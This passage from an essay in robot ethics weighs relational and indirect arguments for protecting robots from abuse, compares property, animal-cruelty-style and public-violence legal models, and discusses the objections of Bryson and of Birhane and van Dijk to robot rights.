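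Gunkel's doubts are good reasons to be careful with machines that might feel, but weaker reasons to stop basing moral status on properties such as the capacity to feel. A doctor cannot observe her patient's pain, and may have no theory of what pain is, but it still matters whether he is in pain. If she learned that he was an actor hired to test her, she would learn something important about what she owed him, even though he had behaved exactly as a real patient would.

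Letting relationships decide who counts is also risky. The man's relationship with his robot dog consists largely of beating it, so if that settled the matter, the robot's mistreatment would be a reason to give it less standing. The risk remains if the wider community's attitude counts for more than his, as a relationalist might say, because whole communities have treated slaves as property. Gunkel quotes the legal scholar Christopher Stone on how often people have defined slaves, women and foreigners as less than human, and Gunkel blames criteria that put a certain idea of the human at the centre. But relationships excluded those people just as effectively. The natural way to explain why slave-owners were wrong about their slaves, and not merely on bad terms with them, is to point to properties the slaves had, namely that they could suffer and had plans of their own.

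A defender of the indirect argument cannot use the relational view to strengthen it, even if she finds that view convincing. If a robot has moral status because of its place in people's lives, then a man who beats it wrongs the robot, even if he never becomes harsher towards people. Nobody needs to show that cruelty to robots carries over to people, so the relational view replaces the indirect argument with a direct one. The defender could keep the indirect argument in case the relational view is false, but she could not rely on both at once, because the indirect argument starts from the premise that robots have no moral status, while on the relational view some do.

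### Three legal forms

A legislature that wanted to restrain people without settling any of this would have several models to choose from.

| Legal form | Whom it binds | May the man beat his own robot dog at home? | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property law | Everyone except the owner | Yes | The owner's loss |
| A rule modelled on animal-cruelty law | Everyone, including the owner | No | Danger to people, or the abuser's character |
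| A ban on public violence | Everyone, but only in public | Yes | Distress to witnesses and public morality |

Property law in most countries can already protect a robot dog, but only as its owner wishes, so the owner may still destroy it.

Animal-cruelty law binds owners, but a legislature could not simply add the word "robot" to it. The laws that Flattery cites, the American Animal Welfare Act of 1966 and the British one of 2006, are written for victims that can suffer. A law for robots would have to forbid something else, such as making a robot show signs of pain without a good reason. It would need exceptions for dental students who make Simroid cry out by mistake and for engineers who kick a robot to test its balance.

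An owner who switched off his robot's sounds and movements before hitting it would not break such a law. A law about dogs that let a man beat his dog as long as he muzzled it would be scandalous. But the indirect argument may support this exception for robots. If people become callous by ignoring signs of pain, hitting a robot that shows none would not make them callous in that way. The law would control how people respond to signs of pain, whether or not the robot was damaged.

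Mamak proposes the narrower ban on public violence. He wants a rule that legislators could adopt soon, and he doubts that they will act on any theory of robots' moral status while experts remain so divided. So he looks for a reason that the law already accepts, using Poland as his example. Polish law forbids indecent acts and indecent language in public, as well as drinking alcohol in public places except where it is sold for drinking there. People may do all of these things at home. In Mamak's view, the law restricts them in public because they make witnesses uncomfortable and offend against public morality. He argues that violence against robots does the same, so a consistent legal system should restrict it in public too.

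Mamak's examples include hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals in the United States destroyed after it travelled through several other countries, and a security robot that a drunk man knocked down and kicked in California in 2019. He cites an analysis of Twitter posts about hitchBOT by people who saw the vandals' conduct as morally corrupt. But these posts are weak evidence, for the same reason that the outcry over Spot is, and the paid volunteers in Küster's study did not share that outcry. A legislature would want to know how ordinary passers-by react before it compared kicking a robot with public nudity.

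Instead of banning acts that upset people, one could also tell the public that robots don't suffer. Mamak replies that the distress does not seem to come from ignorance. He cites a study by Lima and colleagues in which people assigned responsibility and punishment to automated agents without believing that the agents had any mental states. That study is about blaming machines rather than pitying them, so it supports him only loosely. He has better support in the experiments where people hesitated to hit toys that they presumably knew couldn't feel anything.

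Even if Mamak is right about the facts, the ban gives robots a right only in the weakest sense. A ban on drinking in the street does not give beer a right to be left alone. Mamak's proposal protects the interests of passers-by, and the robot's appearance matters because it affects them. He would therefore decide what counts as a robot by how it looks, not by what is inside it.

The ban also fits the indirect argument badly. It covers a drunk who kicks a security robot once, though he is unlikely to form a habit, but not a man who beats his robot at home every evening, who is the person most likely to form one. Mamak would not count this as a fault, because his aim is to keep public places pleasant. But people have found many harmless things offensive in public, including couples of different races holding hands, so a legislature that forbids conduct because it upsets witnesses has to say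 which of their feelings deserve protection. It could reply that couples have a serious interest in living openly, while nobody has a serious interest in kicking robots in the street. That seems right, but public distress is then no longer the whole reason for the ban.

### Opposition for the sake of human welfare

Bryson uses "slaves" to mean only servants that people own. She opposes robot rights because she cares about people, and she thinks it would be wrong to let them believe that their robots are persons. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and she fears that they will spend them on machines that are easier company. For example, someone who does something stupid in front of a robot can delete the event from its memory. She also fears that organisations will use machines to escape responsibility. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there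 to apologise or to call a taxi for passengers with a flight to catch.

These are reasons against treating robots as companions or as responsible agents. They do not count directly against a rule that forbids people to beat lifelike robots, since such a rule does not require anyone to befriend a robot or allow a company to blame one. Bryson says that we have obligations "regarding robots, but not really to them", which is almost exactly how Kant described duties about animals. But she means obligations to society, which include teaching people that robots are only machines.

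Bryson would nevertheless reject a law against what the man does in the private case. In her view, a robot owner has no obligations to his robot beyond the common sense and decency that apply to any artefact. People disapprove of someone who takes a sledgehammer to a rare car, she says, but no law forbids it. She does not consider whether beating a robot might make its owner dangerous. Since she puts human welfare first, convincing evidence that it did would give her a reason to reconsider. On this point, she and a defender of the harm version disagree only about the facts.

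Bryson and defenders of the indirect argument disagree more deeply about what people should feel. Bryson wants builders to store each robot's memories elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a human being or a robot from a burning building. A defender of the indirect argument wants people to keep pitying robots, because she thinks the same pity protects human beings. If she succeeds, a few people may hesitate at the fire. A rule against abuse does not require anyone to rescue a robot, but if it works by encouraging people to respond to robots as they respond to animals, it has a drawback that Bryson is right to mention. Building fewer robots that seem to have feelings would satisfy both sides.

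In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson adds that no discovery about AI can tell us whether to give it moral standing, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. She concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. We would have no obligations *to* a robot that feels nothing, so this principle permits people to build it. But a law could still limit, for other people's sake, what its owner may do with it, and he might resent that nearly as much as he would resent owing something to the robot.

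Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, go further than Bryson and say that robots are not the kind of thing to which anyone could grant or deny rights. In their view, being human means living as a body among other people, and the things people make help them do this without becoming the same sort of being. They also reject the word "slave" for robots, because it suggests that the robot was first a person and was then degraded. And they object to lists that place robots after slaves and women as the next group awaiting liberation, because they argue that such lists lower the standing of the people without raising that of the robots.

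Birhane and van Dijk mainly object that the debate about robot rights distracts from the harm AI already does, especially to people with the least power, through biased decisions, exploited workers and lost privacy. This could be true of any debate about robots, including one about protections that nobody calls rights, since legislators have limited time. But they do not measure how much attention one topic takes from the other, and a short clause in a law on public order would probably take little.

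Birhane and van Dijk also leave room for something close to the indirect argument. They compare a mistreated robot to the actor who screamed at fake shocks in Milgram's obedience study. He suffered no injustice, because nobody hurt him. But some participants were badly shaken, and one later checked the death notices in the local newspaper because he feared he had killed the man. Similarly, they say, the only possible victims of robot slavery are the person who makes himself a slave-owner and perhaps society. They add that society may have reasons to reject practices that do not make us better people, even if no one would do the same to a real victim.

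The comparison is too loose to settle the private case. Milgram's participants believed the screams were real, whereas the man knows his robot dog feels nothing, so he has no reason to be troubled by what he has done to it. Still, the passage shows that two firm opponents of robot rights can accept the indirect argument's conclusion as long as nobody calls it a right.

A defender who wants their support therefore has a practical reason to avoid the word "rights". It encourages people to think that a robot can be wronged. She denies this if she relies on the indirect argument, and Bryson thinks that believing it will lead people to neglect each other.
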